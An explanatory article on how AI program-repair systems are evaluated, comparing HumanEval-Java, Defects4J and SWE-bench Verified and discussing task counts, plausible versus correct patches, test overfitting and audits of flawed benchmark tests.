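# Evaluating AI program repair on function-level and repository-level benchmarks and across programming languages

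## What program repair is and how it is tested

Automated program repair uses software to produce a code change that removes a bug from a program. Older tools relied on fix templates, heuristics or constraint solving. Most current systems use a large language model, a neural network trained on large amounts of text and code to continue whatever text it receives. *A Survey of LLM-based Software Repair* (Yang, Cai and colleagues, 2025) catalogues 66 such systems in its latest version and describes a field that moved quickly from single functions to whole code projects. Evaluators compare systems using benchmarks, which are fixed collections of bugs, each with a rule for deciding whether a fix counts. Three benchmarks recur in the literature. HumanEval-Java has 164 short Java functions with planted errors, Defects4J has more than 800 bugs from real Java projects, and SWE-bench Verified has 500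 problems that users reported in real Python projects.

Developers publish these scores when they release new models, and SWE-bench Verified became a standard figure in such announcements, according to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). OpenAI also says there that it tracks progress in coding capabilities as part of its Preparedness Framework, its policy for severe risks from its own models. In a later post, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, it adds that benchmark results inform its decisions on deployment and safety. OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026, after it found flawed tests and signs that models had seen the solutions.

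### Bugs, patches and tests

A bug is a fault in code that makes a program behave differently from what its developers intended. A patch is a proposed change to that code. Programmers usually write a patch as a diff, which lists the lines to delete, each with a minus sign in front, and the lines to add, each with a plus sign. A few unchanged lines around them let a tool find the right place in the file. Here is a Java function that ought to add two whole numbers but has the wrong operator in it, together with the repair:

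```diff
 int add(int x, int y) {
-    return x - y;
+    return x + y;
 }
```

Evaluators usually check such a change by running tests. A test is a short piece of code that runs part of the program on a chosen input and compares the outcome with the expected one, and a project's test suite is the whole collection of its tests. For the function above a programmer might write two:

```java
assertEquals(5, add(2, 3));
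assertEquals(4, add(4, 0));
```

With the bug in place, `add(2, 3)` returns -1, so its test fails and exposes the bug. The test on `add(4, 0)` passes even before the repair, because subtracting zero and adding zero give the same result. It serves as a regression test, which checks that a patch does not break behaviour that already worked. A patch that always returned 5 would pass the first test but fail the regression test. A patch that returned `x` when `y` is zero, and 5 otherwise, would pass both and still be wrong. Researchers therefore call a patch plausible if it passes all the tests used for grading, and correct if it does what the developers' own fix does.

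Errors of this kind are common in function-level benchmarks, where each bug is in one function and the system receives that function directly. For HumanEvalFix, a benchmark in *OctoPack* (2023), one author planted a bug by hand in each of 164 short solutions. Of these, 25 have a wrong operator, 44 have a wrong value, and 33 are missing some necessary logic.

### How a model learns to repair code

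A language model learns to fix bugs through training, not from hand-written rules. In pretraining, developers run a very large body of code through the model and adjust its internal numbers so that it gets better at predicting the next token, which is a word, symbol or fragment of a word. *Impact of Code Language Models on Automated Program Repair* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an addition function: after `int add(int x, int y) { return` the model should produce `x`, and then `+`. Although this training isn't aimed at bugs, a model that reliably predicts how an addition function continues can also replace a faulty line with the usual one.

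Pretrained models can fix many bugs without any repair training. Jiang and colleagues tested ten of them on 442 Java bugs, allowing ten attempts per bug and checking by hand the patches that passed the tests. The strongest, InCoder-6B, fixed 105 bugs with no repair training, while the best of four specialised repair tools fixed 61. Java made up only 4% of the 159 GB of code in InCoder's pretraining, but that is still about 6 GB. One bug was in a greatest common divisor function, `gcd`, which called itself with its two arguments in the wrong order. Several pretrained models fixed it without seeing the faulty line, while the specialised tools all failed despite seeing it. Jiang and colleagues attributed the difference to pretraining, from which the models had learned what "gcd" stands for.

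Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a smaller set of examples of the task itself. Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned models on about 129,000 pairs of buggy and fixed code from the histories of open-source Java projects. InCoder-6B went from 105 repairs to 161, while CodeT5-large, which was pretrained on rather different tasks, went from 11 to 125. The gain from fine-tuning therefore depends heavily on the base model, meaning the model before fine-tuning.

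Reinforcement learning trains a model without worked examples. The model writes patches, a procedure scores them, and training makes patches like the high-scoring ones more likely. In *BoostAPR*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) combine it with fine-tuning, starting from Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an openly available code model. They first fine-tuned the model on repairs to Python projects written by a stronger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, keeping only the roughly 35% that passed every test. The fine-tuned model then wrote four patches per training task, and they scored each patch on whether it applied cleanly and what share of the tests it passed, with a deduction for long edits. They used these results to train two smaller models, one to estimate how good a whole patch is and one to estimate which edited lines contributed to that quality. The two models' estimates were then used as the reward for reinforcement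 learning.

On SWE-bench Verified, the base model solved 17.8% of the tasks on the first attempt. Fine-tuning raised this to 23.4%. Reinforcement learning raised it to 38.3% with the whole-patch score and to 40.7% with line-by-line credit. On this benchmark, reinforcement learning from test results thus helped much more than fine-tuning on examples.

Li and colleagues describe Java as absent from the training data, but that can only be true of the repair training. The base model fixed 64.0% of the HumanEval-Java bugs before that training, so it must have learned a good deal of Java in pretraining.

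### A repair that starts with a search

In a large project, a developer has to find the code responsible for a problem before changing it. Many open-source projects keep their code on GitHub, a website where users can file an issue (a written report of a problem or a request) and developers can answer with a pull request (a set of changes offered for merging into the project). *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) turns pairs of issues and pull requests into tasks, and the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified come from it.

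One of them comes from Django, a Python framework for building websites. The issue is titled "ModelBackend.authenticate() shouldn't make a database query when username is None". The code that logs people in queries the database even when nobody has supplied a username. A system working on this task receives the issue text and all of Django's code as it stood before the fix.

The title contains a class and a method but no file. To find the file, the model uses the scaffold, the program around it that lets it search files, edit code and run tests. A sensible first step is to search the project for `ModelBackend` and open the results until it finds the definition, which is in `django/contrib/auth/backends.py`. The model then has to work out what the method does. If the method receives no username, it falls back on whichever other field the site uses for logging in, such as an email address,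 and then queries the database. The gold patch, the fix that Django's developers made, adds two lines just after the fallback so that the method returns immediately if the username or password is still missing.

The repair also depends on where those two lines go. If they came before the fallback, they would reject every user whose login arrives under the other field, because the username would still be empty at that point. The change would resolve the original complaint but break logins on some sites. Regression tests are meant to catch this kind of damage.

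*Characterizing the Failure Modes of LLMs in Resolving Real-World GitHub Issues* (2026) describes how an evaluation service grades a patch. The service takes the old snapshot of the project, applies the system's patch and the tests that the developers wrote for their own fix (the gold patch), and runs the relevant part of the test suite. Tests that fail before the gold patch and pass after it are labeled FAIL_TO_PASS. For the Django issue, such a test could count the database queries and require zero. Tests that pass both before and after are labeled PASS_TO_PASS and check for regressions. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), the system sees neither set, and its patch must pass every test in both. A partial fix therefore gets no credit. The resolve rate is the share of tasks on which the system's patch passes.

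The edit is usually small compared with the codebase that must be searched. Jimenez and colleagues report that the average SWE-bench project has 3,010 files and 438,000 lines, excluding tests, while the average gold patch edits 33 lines in 1.7 files. The issue a model must work from to find the fix averages 195 words.

### Three meanings of "repository-level"

A repository is all of a project's files, and researchers call tasks like the Django one repository-level. *Knowledge-Centric Automated Issue Resolution* (2026) applies the term to SWE-bench, and *Kozuchi Agent* (2026) places SWE-bench at the end of a series of benchmarks that began with single functions. The term covers where the bug came from, how much code the system has to search, and how the evaluator grades the fix, but these three properties don't always occur together.

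Defects4J is hard to classify as function-level or repository-level. Its bugs come from real Java projects such as Google's Closure compiler, so Li and colleagues list it as repository-level beside SWE-bench Verified. Their system answers with a diff against the project, which is graded with Defects4J's own test command. Jiang and colleagues kept only the 238 bugs that lie in one unbroken block of lines. They gave each model the function (or, for some models, just the part before the bug), told it where the bug was, and ran the developers' tests on the patched program. Their evaluation is repository-level in where its bugs come from and how patches are graded, but function-level in how much code the model has to search. Li and colleagues' system may not have to search much either, since its training prompts already contain "relevant code snippets" from the project.

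Jimenez and colleagues measured the effect of search by changing how files were selected while keeping the issues and tests the same. In their ordinary setup, a keyword-matching program picked the files shown to the model, and Claude 2, the best model they tried, resolved 1.96% of the tasks. It resolved 4.8% when given the files that the gold patch edits (the "oracle" setting), and 5.9% when those files were cut down to the edited lines and 15 lines on either side. These scores are from 2023, and leading models had passed 80% on SWE-bench Verified by early 2026, but the comparison still isolates the effect of search. Removing the need to search tripled Claude 2's score but left more than nine in ten tasks unsolved, so writing the fix was also a severe obstacle for that model.

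The amount of search required in training also affects what a fine-tuned model learns. Jimenez and colleagues trained SWE-Llama on examples that always came with the right files. Given the right files at test time, its 13-billion-parameter version resolved 91 tasks, not far behind Claude 2's 110. Given the keyword-matched files, it resolved 0.70% of tasks. The researchers suspect it had learned to edit every file in its input, which works only when all of those files need editing.

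At the other extreme, *SWE-sweep* (2026) withholds the issue text, so an agent has to find the bug in the repository on its own. The table compares this setup with the others.

| Benchmark and set-up | Origin of the bug | What the system has to search | Grading |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval-Java, as Jiang and colleagues ran it | Planted by hand in a short function | One function, location given | That function's tests, then a check by hand |
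| Defects4J, as Jiang and colleagues ran it | Real Java projects | One function, location given | Developers' tests, then a check by hand |
| SWE-bench, "oracle" setting | Real GitHub issues | The files that the gold patch edits | Hidden tests, including regression tests |
| SWE-bench, ordinary setting | Real GitHub issues | The whole repository, with the issue as a guide | Hidden tests, including regression tests |
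| SWE-sweep | Real code changes with a known fix | The whole repository, with no issue text | Tests added with the fix |

Tasks taken from real projects are not always repairs in the strict sense. SWE-bench (Jimenez et al.) includes issues that request new features, so its resolve rate partly measures the ability to add features. SWE-sweep is stricter and excludes enhancements, refactoring and documentation changes.

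Evaluators can also grade a patch without running it, by measuring how closely its text resembles the developers' fix. Jiang and colleagues criticise earlier evaluations on CodeXGLUE, a collection of code tasks that comes without tests or the surrounding project, for having to rely on this method. They note that many patches that score well on resemblance do not fix the bug.

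## How HumanEval-Java, Defects4J and SWE-bench Verified were built

HumanEval-Java contains bugs written for the benchmark, while Defects4J and SWE-bench use bugs from the histories of real projects. The programs in those two are much larger, but the fixes for their bugs were already public when the benchmarks were built.

### HumanEval-Java

Jiang and colleagues made HumanEval-Java because they suspected that models had already seen the bugs in existing Java benchmarks. They checked two public code collections used for pretraining. CodeSearchNet contained four of the Defects4J projects, and the GitHub code on Google's BigQuery contained the entire Defects4J repository.

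Jiang and colleagues built HumanEval-Java from HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python exercises that OpenAI published in 2021 to test whether models can write code. OpenAI's researchers wrote the exercises by hand so that models would not already have trained on copies from the web. Jiang and colleagues translated the solutions and tests into Java by hand, using JUnit, the usual Java testing framework, for the tests. They then added a bug to each correct Java program. The benchmark includes both versions, with the correct one as the reference fix.

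One exercise, `strongest_extension`, takes a class name and a list of extension names. The strength of an extension is its number of capital letters minus its number of lowercase letters, and the function should return the class name joined to the strongest extension. The buggy Java version swaps the two counts. It also replaces its current choice with each new extension, whether or not the new one is stronger, so it always picks the last one in the list. Any test in which the strongest extension comes earlier will expose the bug.

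Some of the bugs are a single wrong operator, and others are logical errors that take several lines to fix. ASSERT-KTH's *HumanEval-Java*, a copy of the benchmark maintained by a research group at KTH, a university in Stockholm, lists 27 kinds of planted change and 240 uses of them, so the average bug combines one or two. The most common are added conditional branches and altered loop conditions, with 25 each. Altered arithmetic operators, the textbook example of a planted bug, account for only 14.

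Jiang and colleagues describe all 164 bugs as single-hunk, meaning the buggy code is one continuous stretch of lines. But in *RepairLLaMA*, Silva, Fang and Monperrus (2023) give `strongest_extension` as an example of a bug that needs edits in several places. Both descriptions can be true if the stretch runs from the first changed line to the last, including any correct lines in between. A system asked to replace that stretch therefore sometimes needs to keep some of its lines unchanged.

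The programs are short. In *EvalRepair Java*, an extended edition of the benchmark, the longest buggy program has about 2,230 characters, including comments. Some programs open with a comment explaining what the function should do, so a system can compare the code with its purpose. These comments are inconsistent, though. For the exercise `hex_key`, the explanation appears above the corrected class but not the buggy one.

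The original exercises also have few tests, about seven each. *MORepair* (2024), which introduced the extended edition, raised the average to 583 by adding tests from EvalPlus, a project that writes extra tests for HumanEval. The added tests are meant to catch wrong patches that the original ones would miss.

#### 162, 163 or 164 tasks

Published evaluations give different bug counts for HumanEval-Java. Jiang and colleagues count 164, as do *Fight Fire with Fire* (2024) and *Wisdom and Delusion of LLM Ensembles for Code Generation and Repair* (2025). The count is 163 in *Exploring Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning of Large Language Model on Automated Program Repair* (2024), *DebugRepair* (2026), and Hemati Moghadam, Lijzenga and Zaytsev's *Comparative Analysis of Pre-Trained Code Language Models for Automated Program Repair* (2025), as well as in the extended edition. Silva and colleagues use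 162, as does *CigaR* (2024).

The reason is unclear. The two tasks were probably missing before anyone filtered the benchmark, perhaps because they were absent from the copy in use or would not build. Silva and colleagues kept only bugs that lie within one function, which could have removed two tasks, but *CigaR* applies the same filter and reports 162 tasks both before and after filtering.

The choice of total has a small effect on a score. A system that fixes 105 bugs scores 64.0% out of 164, 64.4% out of 163 and 64.8% out of 162. Still, two systems whose scores differ by less than a point may have fixed the same number of bugs, so comparing raw counts is safer.

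*Fight Fire with Fire* points out that HumanEval-Java is also the name of a code-generation dataset, in which the model writes each function from a description and has no bug to repair. At least two other sets of buggy Java programs derive from the same 164 exercises: the Java part of HumanEvalFix, and a set that Li and colleagues describe making for BoostAPR with their own mutation rules. A score on one of these buggy sets is weak evidence of how a system would do on the others, because the bugs are different.

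### QuixBugs

Researchers often run a second function-level set, QuixBugs, alongside HumanEval-Java. Jiang and colleagues tested ten models on 442 Java bugs, of which 164 came from HumanEval-Java, 40 from QuixBugs and 238 from Defects4J.

QuixBugs comes from the Quixey Challenge, a contest that gave developers one minute to fix a program with a bug on a single line, according to *A Comprehensive Study of Automatic Program Repair on the QuixBugs Benchmark* (2018). Its 40 programs implement well-known algorithms such as quicksort and mergesort, and include the `gcd` function from the previous section. *Practical Program Repair in the Era of Large Pre-trained Language Models* (2022) explains that the programs were originally in Python and that the Java versions are translations with the same bugs.

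The original QuixBugs release was awkward to use for automated repair. It had files of inputs and expected outputs for 31 programs, but for each of the other nine it had only a Java class that printed the result without checking it. It also had no corrected Java versions. The 2018 study provided JUnit tests and reference solutions, and contributed the tests to the main QuixBugs repository.

QuixBugs has the same bugs in Python and Java, which makes it useful for comparing a system's performance across the two languages. The two versions don't match exactly, though. *Keep the Conversation Going* (2023) classifies all 40 Python bugs as single-line, but only 36 of the Java bugs. With 40 tasks per language, one lucky repair also raises the score by 2.5 percentage points.

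### Defects4J

René Just and colleagues built Defects4J for research on software testing and released it in 2014. Repair researchers adopted it afterwards. The six open-source projects in its early versions average 129,592 lines of Java, according to *Empirical Review of Java Program Repair Tools* (2019).

The builders made each task from a commit, which is a recorded change to a project:

1. They used the project's bug tracker to find a commit that fixed a reported bug.
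2. They ran the developers' tests on the fixed program and again with the fix undone. They kept the bug only if at least one test failed without the fix and passed with it. Researchers call this a triggering test.
3. They removed by hand any part of the commit that had nothing to do with the bug, such as tidied code or a new feature.
4. They applied the remaining fix in reverse to the fixed program, which produced the buggy version.

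The two versions therefore differ only in the repair, and the gold patch contains no unrelated changes. The drawback is that the buggy version is the later, fixed program with the repair removed, so it may never have existed in the project's history.

The evaluator works with Defects4J through a command-line tool. These commands fetch the buggy version of bug 5 in JFreeChart, a library for drawing charts, then compile it and run the tests:

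```bash
defects4j checkout -p Chart -v 5b -w chart_5_buggy
cd chart_5_buggy
defects4j compile
defects4j test
```

Replacing `5b` with `5f` fetches the fixed version. Projects use the Java build tools Maven or Ant, and the Defects4J commands hide most of the differences between them.

Silva and colleagues use this bug to show why even a repair inside one function can be hard to describe to a model. The faulty method, `addOrUpdate`, adds a point to a data series or replaces an existing one. The developers added a branch near the top for series that allow several points with the same x value, then simplified a condition further down. A system that expects one buggy line can't represent both edits. The edits are further apart in bug 86 of the Apache Commons Math library, where the developers removed a check and put a similar one more than 20 lines further down.

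Defects4J tasks have no issue text, so Li and colleagues give their system the failing tests instead. Martinez and Franch (2026) note in *Dissecting the SWE-Bench Leaderboards* that these tests come from the commit that fixed the bug or from later ones, so they did not exist when a user first reported the problem. A system can run them, read the error message and try again, whereas on SWE-bench it has to reproduce the bug itself. Researchers usually also use the same tests to judge whether a Defects4J patch is plausible.

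#### Versions 1.2 and 2.0

Defects4J version 1.2 has 395 bugs from six projects, which are JFreeChart, the Closure compiler, Commons Lang, Commons Math, Mockito and Joda-Time. Version 2.0 added eleven projects and more bugs from Closure, bringing the total to 835 bugs in 17 projects. Version 3.0 has 854 bugs and runs on Java 11, but most evaluations still use 2.0.

Papers differ on how many bugs the two parts contain. The maintainers retired four of the original 395 bugs, leaving 391. Adding the 444 new bugs that Jiang and colleagues count gives 835. *DebugRepair* reaches the same total by adding 440 new bugs to the original 395. *Keep the Conversation Going* combines 391 old bugs with 438 new ones, for a total of 829.

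A bigger problem is that "Defects4J 2.0" can mean either the whole release of 835 bugs or only the 440 or so that the release added. The second usage arose because older repair tools had published results on version 1.2, so researchers comparing against them reported the original bugs separately and labeled the rest "2.0". Jiang and colleagues do this, and so does *Keep the Conversation Going*. A claim that a system fixed 100 bugs "on Defects4J 2.0" could therefore mean 12% of the bugs or 23%.

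The label "Defects4J 1.2" can be unreliable. *How Far Can We Go with Practical Function-Level Program Repair?* (2024) lists 140 Closure bugs under version 1.2, which has only 133. The paper apparently sorted bugs by project instead of by release, so it counted some later Closure bugs as part of version 1.2.

#### Which bugs an evaluation keeps

Few evaluations use all 835 bugs. Most keep only those whose fix is small enough for the system's input format, but researchers who apply the same filter get different counts. *How Far Can We Go with Practical Function-Level Program Repair?* finds 522 bugs whose fix lies within one function, while Silva and colleagues find 488. *Exploring Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning of Large Language Model on Automated Program Repair* uses 217 single-hunk bugs and credits the selection to Jiang and colleagues, who report 238.

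Wider filters also produce different counts. *Better Understanding, Better Fixes?* (2026) requires every changed location to lie inside a function and excludes fixes that only insert a whole new function. After checking that the programs compile and that a test exposes the bug, it keeps 832 bugs. The 2024 function-level study includes fixes that span several functions and keeps 665.

| Bugs | What the number covers | Where it appears |
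|---|---|---|
| 835 | All of version 2.0 | Li and colleagues |
| 832 | Every change inside some function | *Better Understanding, Better Fixes?* |
| 665 | Fixes in one function or several | *How Far Can We Go with Practical Function-Level Program Repair?* |
| 522 | Fixes in one function | *How Far Can We Go with Practical Function-Level Program Repair?* |
| 488 | Fixes in one function | Silva and colleagues |
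| 444 | Bugs added in version 2.0 | Jiang and colleagues |
| 391 | Version 1.2 without the retired bugs | *Keep the Conversation Going* |
| 238 | Fixes in one stretch of lines, both versions | Jiang and colleagues |

The choice of denominator matters far more for Defects4J than the missing tasks do for HumanEval-Java. Silva and colleagues' system correctly fixed 144 bugs, which is 29.5% of the 488 single-function bugs they counted, 27.6% of the 522 in the other single-function count and 17.2% of the full benchmark. The last figure is unfairly low because they never tried the remaining bugs, but a reader who sees "144 of 835" in a comparison table may not know that.

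Defects4J's other weakness is its age. Renzullo, Reiter and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Program Repair*, observe that the most popular repair benchmarks predate the use of machine learning in the field and were not designed for it. The Defects4J fixes have been public for years, and a model may have seen them in training. One newer alternative is *GitBug-Java* (2024), with 199 bugs from 55 projects, all fixed in 2023. It packages each bug with an environment that runs offline, so a task still works if a library it depends on disappears from the internet. Its small size is a limitation, and Silva and colleagues could use only the 90 bugs with a fix inside a single function.

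### SWE-bench and SWE-bench Verified

Jimenez and colleagues built SWE-bench from 12 popular Python projects. They collected about 90,000 pull requests and kept the merged ones that resolved an issue and changed at least one test file. For each one, they installed the project as it stood at the time and ran the tests with and without the change. They dropped pull requests where no test went from failing to passing, which left 2,294 tasks.

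The Django login issue from the previous section became a task in this way. Its identifier, `django__django-11451`, combines the project name and the pull request number. The code change in that pull request became the gold patch, and the changes to test files became the hidden tests.

Unlike Defects4J, SWE-bench Verified keeps any unrelated changes in its pull requests. For example, OpenAI found that the pull request behind one task from SymPy, a library for symbolic mathematics, resolved three separate issues in one function. The task description covers only one of them, but the hidden tests cover all three.

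OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 because of faults in SWE-bench. Some tests rejected correct fixes, some issues were too vague to have a single right answer, and some tests passed or failed depending on the operating system or Python version. OpenAI had experienced software engineers review 1,699 of the 2,294 tasks. Three engineers checked each task independently. The final set has 500 tasks, some of which still have flawed tests.

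#### What the 500 tasks look like

SWE-bench Verified draws its 500 tasks unevenly from 12 projects. Django accounts for 231 of them, or 46%, up from 37% in the full benchmark, and SymPy accounts for another 75. The plotting library seaborn has two tasks and the web framework Flask has one. A system that works well with Django's code and test runner therefore has an advantage on nearly half the benchmark, and the score barely reflects performance on the smallest projects.

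OpenAI also asked the reviewers how long each fix would take an experienced engineer who had already spent a few hours getting to know the project. They estimated that just under 40% of the 500 tasks would take less than 15 minutes and that only 45 would take more than an hour. By the same reviewers' estimates, more than a fifth of the tasks in the original SWE-bench would take over an hour. Screening for clear descriptions and fair tests also removed many of the longer tasks, probably because a large change is harder to specify completely in an issue.

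The gold patches are correspondingly short. The paper on SWE-bench Pro, a later benchmark, reports that 161 tasks in SWE-bench Verified need a change of only one or two lines. Jimenez and colleagues report an average of 33 lines for the full SWE-bench, which overstates the size of a typical Verified fix.

SWE-bench Lite is another, smaller subset, with 300 tasks whose gold patches each change only one file. In *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026), Martinez and Franch compared the public leaderboards for the two subsets as of September 2025. The median entry resolved 46.6% of the tasks on Verified and 32% on Lite. They suggest the gap arose because OpenAI's reviewers filtered out tasks that were too hard or unsolvable when they built Verified. That is plausible, but the comparison cannot isolate the effect of filtering because the two leaderboards contain different systems. Few teams submitted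 to Lite in 2025, while Verified kept receiving entries built on newer models.

### Newer repository-level sets in other languages

All of SWE-bench Verified is in Python, so researchers have built similar benchmarks for other languages. Multi-SWE-bench has 1,632 tasks in Java, TypeScript, JavaScript, Go, Rust, C and C++. SWE-bench Multilingual has 300 tasks, and *OPEN-SWE-TRACES* (Ahmad, Ludwig et al., 2026) lists its languages as C, C++, Go, Java, JavaScript/TypeScript, PHP, Ruby and Rust. Only around forty of its tasks are in Java, so a Java score from it alone is a rough estimate. SWE-bench Pro focuses on longer tasks, and its public set has 731 tasks in Python, Go and JavaScript/TypeScript. In February 2026, OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified.

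Scores on these sets are not interchangeable with scores on Verified. Ahmad and colleagues list Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, at 80.9% on Verified, 76.2% on Multilingual and 52.0% on Pro. Unfamiliar languages alone cannot explain the drop on Pro, since the model did well on Multilingual, which covers more languages.

Agent scaffolds also need to be adapted to run on other languages. Ahmad and colleagues used versions of OpenHands and SWE-agent that other researchers had adapted. Compiled languages leave build files in the project folder, and these can end up in the patch unless the scaffold excludes them. The adapted OpenHands also fixes a bug that turned tabs into spaces in printed diffs, which could make a patch for a language like Go impossible to apply. Without such checks, an evaluator may mistake a scaffold failure for a model failure.

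### The three benchmarks side by side

The table describes each benchmark as its makers released it. Individual evaluations often change the second and third rows.

| | HumanEval-Java | Defects4J 2.0 | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the bugs | Planted by hand in translated programming exercises | Fixes from 17 open-source projects, undone to restore the bug | Issues and merged pull requests from 12 open-source projects |
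| What the system has to search | One short program | A whole project | A whole project |
| Information supplied | Buggy program, sometimes with a description of its purpose; a list of fault locations; tests | Buggy project and its tests, including at least one that fails; no issue text | Issue text and the project before the fix; the grading tests stay hidden |
| Grading | About seven tests per task | The project's own tests, often followed by a comparison with the gold patch | Hidden tests that the fix must make pass, plus regression tests |
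| Language | Java | Java | Python |
| Size | 164 tasks (162 or 163 in some papers) | 835 tasks, usually filtered | 500 tasks, 231 of them from Django |

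## When a patch that passes the tests counts as a fix

Two evaluations can run the same tests and still count different things as a fix. Silva and colleagues grade patches in four ways. The table shows each one for the `add` function from the first section, whose gold patch is `return x + y;`.

| Grade | What the patch has to do | A patch that gets this far and no further |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | Pass all the tests | `return y == 0 ? x : 5;` |
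| Semantic match | Behave like the gold patch, in the judgment of people who read both | `return y + x;` |
| AST match | Have the same syntax tree as the gold patch | `return x+y;` |
| Exact match | Have the same text as the gold patch, including spaces | `return x + y;` |

A patch is plausible if it passes the tests. Stricter grades require it to match the developer's fix in behavior (a semantic match), in abstract syntax tree (AST), or exactly. The AST is the structure that a compiler builds from source code, and it ignores spacing and line breaks. Counts can only fall or stay the same as the grade gets stricter. On Defects4J, Silva and colleagues' system has 195 plausible repairs and 124 exact matches. The plausible count overstates what a system can do because an incorrect patch can pass the tests. The exact and AST counts understate it because they reject correct repairs, such as `return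 y + x;` where the developer wrote `return x + y;`. Papers on Defects4J usually count semantic matches, which they call "correct".

A program can check every grade except the semantic match, which people have to judge. Silva and colleagues had two authors independently label each plausible patch that was not already an AST or exact match, and a third author settled their disagreements. *SiblingRepair* (2026) had 1,751 plausible patches to judge, so its three authors took a third each. They were confident about 1,529 and discussed the other 222. This takes much less work, but if an author is confident in a wrong label, nobody else checks it.

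Some studies do not manually review every patch that passes the tests. *The Impact of Fine-tuning Large Language Models on Automated Program Repair* (2025) focuses on plausible patches and counts a bug as repaired if any of ten attempts passes the tests. *Memory-Efficient Large Language Models for Program Repair with Semantic-Guided Patch Generation* (2024) uses correct counts to compare its system with rival tools and plausible counts everywhere else, because of a lack of reviewers. The measure of success can therefore differ between tables in the same paper.

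The share of plausible patches that are correct varies too much to estimate correct counts from plausible ones at a fixed rate. *BRIEF* (2026) tests a method that gives a repair agent a plan before it writes a patch. On Defects4J, the agent made 336 plausible repairs with GPT-6-Luna, of which 256 (76%) were correct, and 238 with DeepSeek-V3.2, of which 204 (86%) were correct. *PracRepair* (2026) reports 413 plausible repairs, of which 333 (81%) were correct. The shares are lower in *SiblingRepair*, where the systems worked from an automatic estimate of the bug's location. On Defects4J 1.2, one system there had 225 plausible repairs, of which 94 (42%) were correct, and another had 87, of which 58 (67%) were correct. The first system therefore had 2.6 times as many plausible repairs as the second, but 1.6 times as many correct ones.

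SWE-bench checks only whether a patch is plausible, meaning that it passes the tests. Martinez and Franch describe the resolve rate, the share of issues with such a patch, as the main measure on its leaderboards. BoostAPR's 40.7% on SWE-bench Verified is a resolve rate. A paper that reports a resolve rate beside a count of correct Defects4J patches is using two different standards, because a correct patch must do more than pass the tests.

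### Where the distinction came from

*An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* (Qi, Long and colleagues, 2015) re-examined the patches of GenProg, a tool that makes random edits to a program and favours the ones that pass more tests. Earlier work had credited GenProg with fixing 55 of 105 bugs in C programs, but only 2 of the 105 had a correct patch. For 37 of the 55, no reported patch produced the right output even on the tests used to accept it, because some acceptance scripts only checked that the program exited without an error code.

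Of GenProg's 110 plausible patches, 104 amounted to deleting functionality. Removing the code that a failing test runs often makes the test pass, provided no other test needs that code. Qi and colleagues then built Kali, a tool that can only remove functionality. It found plausible patches for 27 bugs and correct ones for 3, more than GenProg on both counts.

Smith, Barr and colleagues tested whether patches that pass one test suite also pass another in *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?* (2015). They used 998 buggy programs that students had submitted in a beginners' C course, where each assignment had two independent test suites. GenProg built its patches with one suite, and the researchers scored them on the other. The median patch passed all of the first suite but only 75% of the second. The researchers called this overfitting, and found less of it when the first suite was more thorough.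 The students overfitted to the tests about as much as the repair tools did.

A repair system can overfit to the tests on Defects4J, while SWE-bench prevents this by hiding its grading tests. Even so, repair systems have improved a great deal. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2025) cites an early manual review that found only 11 of 84 plausible patches on Defects4J (13%) correct, against roughly 80% in *BRIEF* and *PracRepair*.

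### Tests that reject good fixes

A benchmark can have some tests that are too strict, which lower scores by rejecting good patches, and others that are too weak, which raise scores by accepting bad ones. These errors don't reliably cancel out, because they fall on different tasks and affect some systems more than others.

In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently over 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task independently, and another team checked any fault they reported. The reviewers found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks. In 35.5%, the tests required particular implementation details and so rejected working solutions. In 18.8%, the tests checked for functionality not mentioned in the task description. The other 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

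The task pylint-4551 has tests that are too strict. Pylint is a tool that checks Python code, and it includes a program called pyreverse that draws class diagrams. A user complained that pyreverse ignores type hints. For a parameter declared as `a: str = None`, the user wanted the diagram to show `a : String`. The developers' fix included a new function called `get_annotation`, and one of their test files imports it by name:

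```python
from pylint.pyreverse.utils import get_annotation, get_visibility, infer_node
```

The name `get_annotation` does not appear in the issue. If a patch solves the problem without a function of that name, Python raises an import error at this line and cannot load the test file, so every test in the file fails.

The pull request for sympy-18199, discussed in the previous section, resolved three issues at once. The function `nthroot_mod(a, n, p)` looks for numbers x such that x to the power n leaves the same remainder as a on division by p. If p divides a, then x = 0 is a solution, but a user reported that the function misses it. The user's example is `nthroot_mod(17*17, 5, 17)`, where 17 × 17 and 0 to the fifth power both leave remainder 0. Adding this root satisfies the issue, but the pull request also added support for composite (non-prime) values of p. OpenAI found that models often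 made the requested fix correctly but failed the tests for the other two issues.

OpenAI chose tasks that a strong model kept failing, and an unfair test is one reason to fail, so the 59.4% figure is not an error rate for the whole benchmark. But it corresponds to 82 tasks, so at least 16.4% of the 500 are flawed. A system that solved every fair task and none of the flawed ones would score at most 83.6%. The best published score at the time was 80.9%. Models can still pass some flawed tasks if they remember the original fix, and OpenAI found evidence of this.

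Because the audit covered only tasks that o3 struggled with, it was also unlikely to find tests that are too weak.

#### The audit of SWE-bench Pro

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as the replacement, then audited it later in 2026. An automated filter examined the instructions, tests and model attempts for the 731 public tasks and flagged 286. In one review of the flagged tasks, AI agents investigated each task with access to its code and test environment, and a researcher made the final decision. The review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the public tasks. In another, five engineers examined each flagged task, and the review found 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks are broken and withdrew its recommendation.

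The faults again included overly strict tests and descriptions that left out requirements. Some descriptions also pointed towards the wrong behaviour, and some tests covered so little that an incomplete fix could pass. The engineers named low coverage as the most common fault for 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% in the agents' review.

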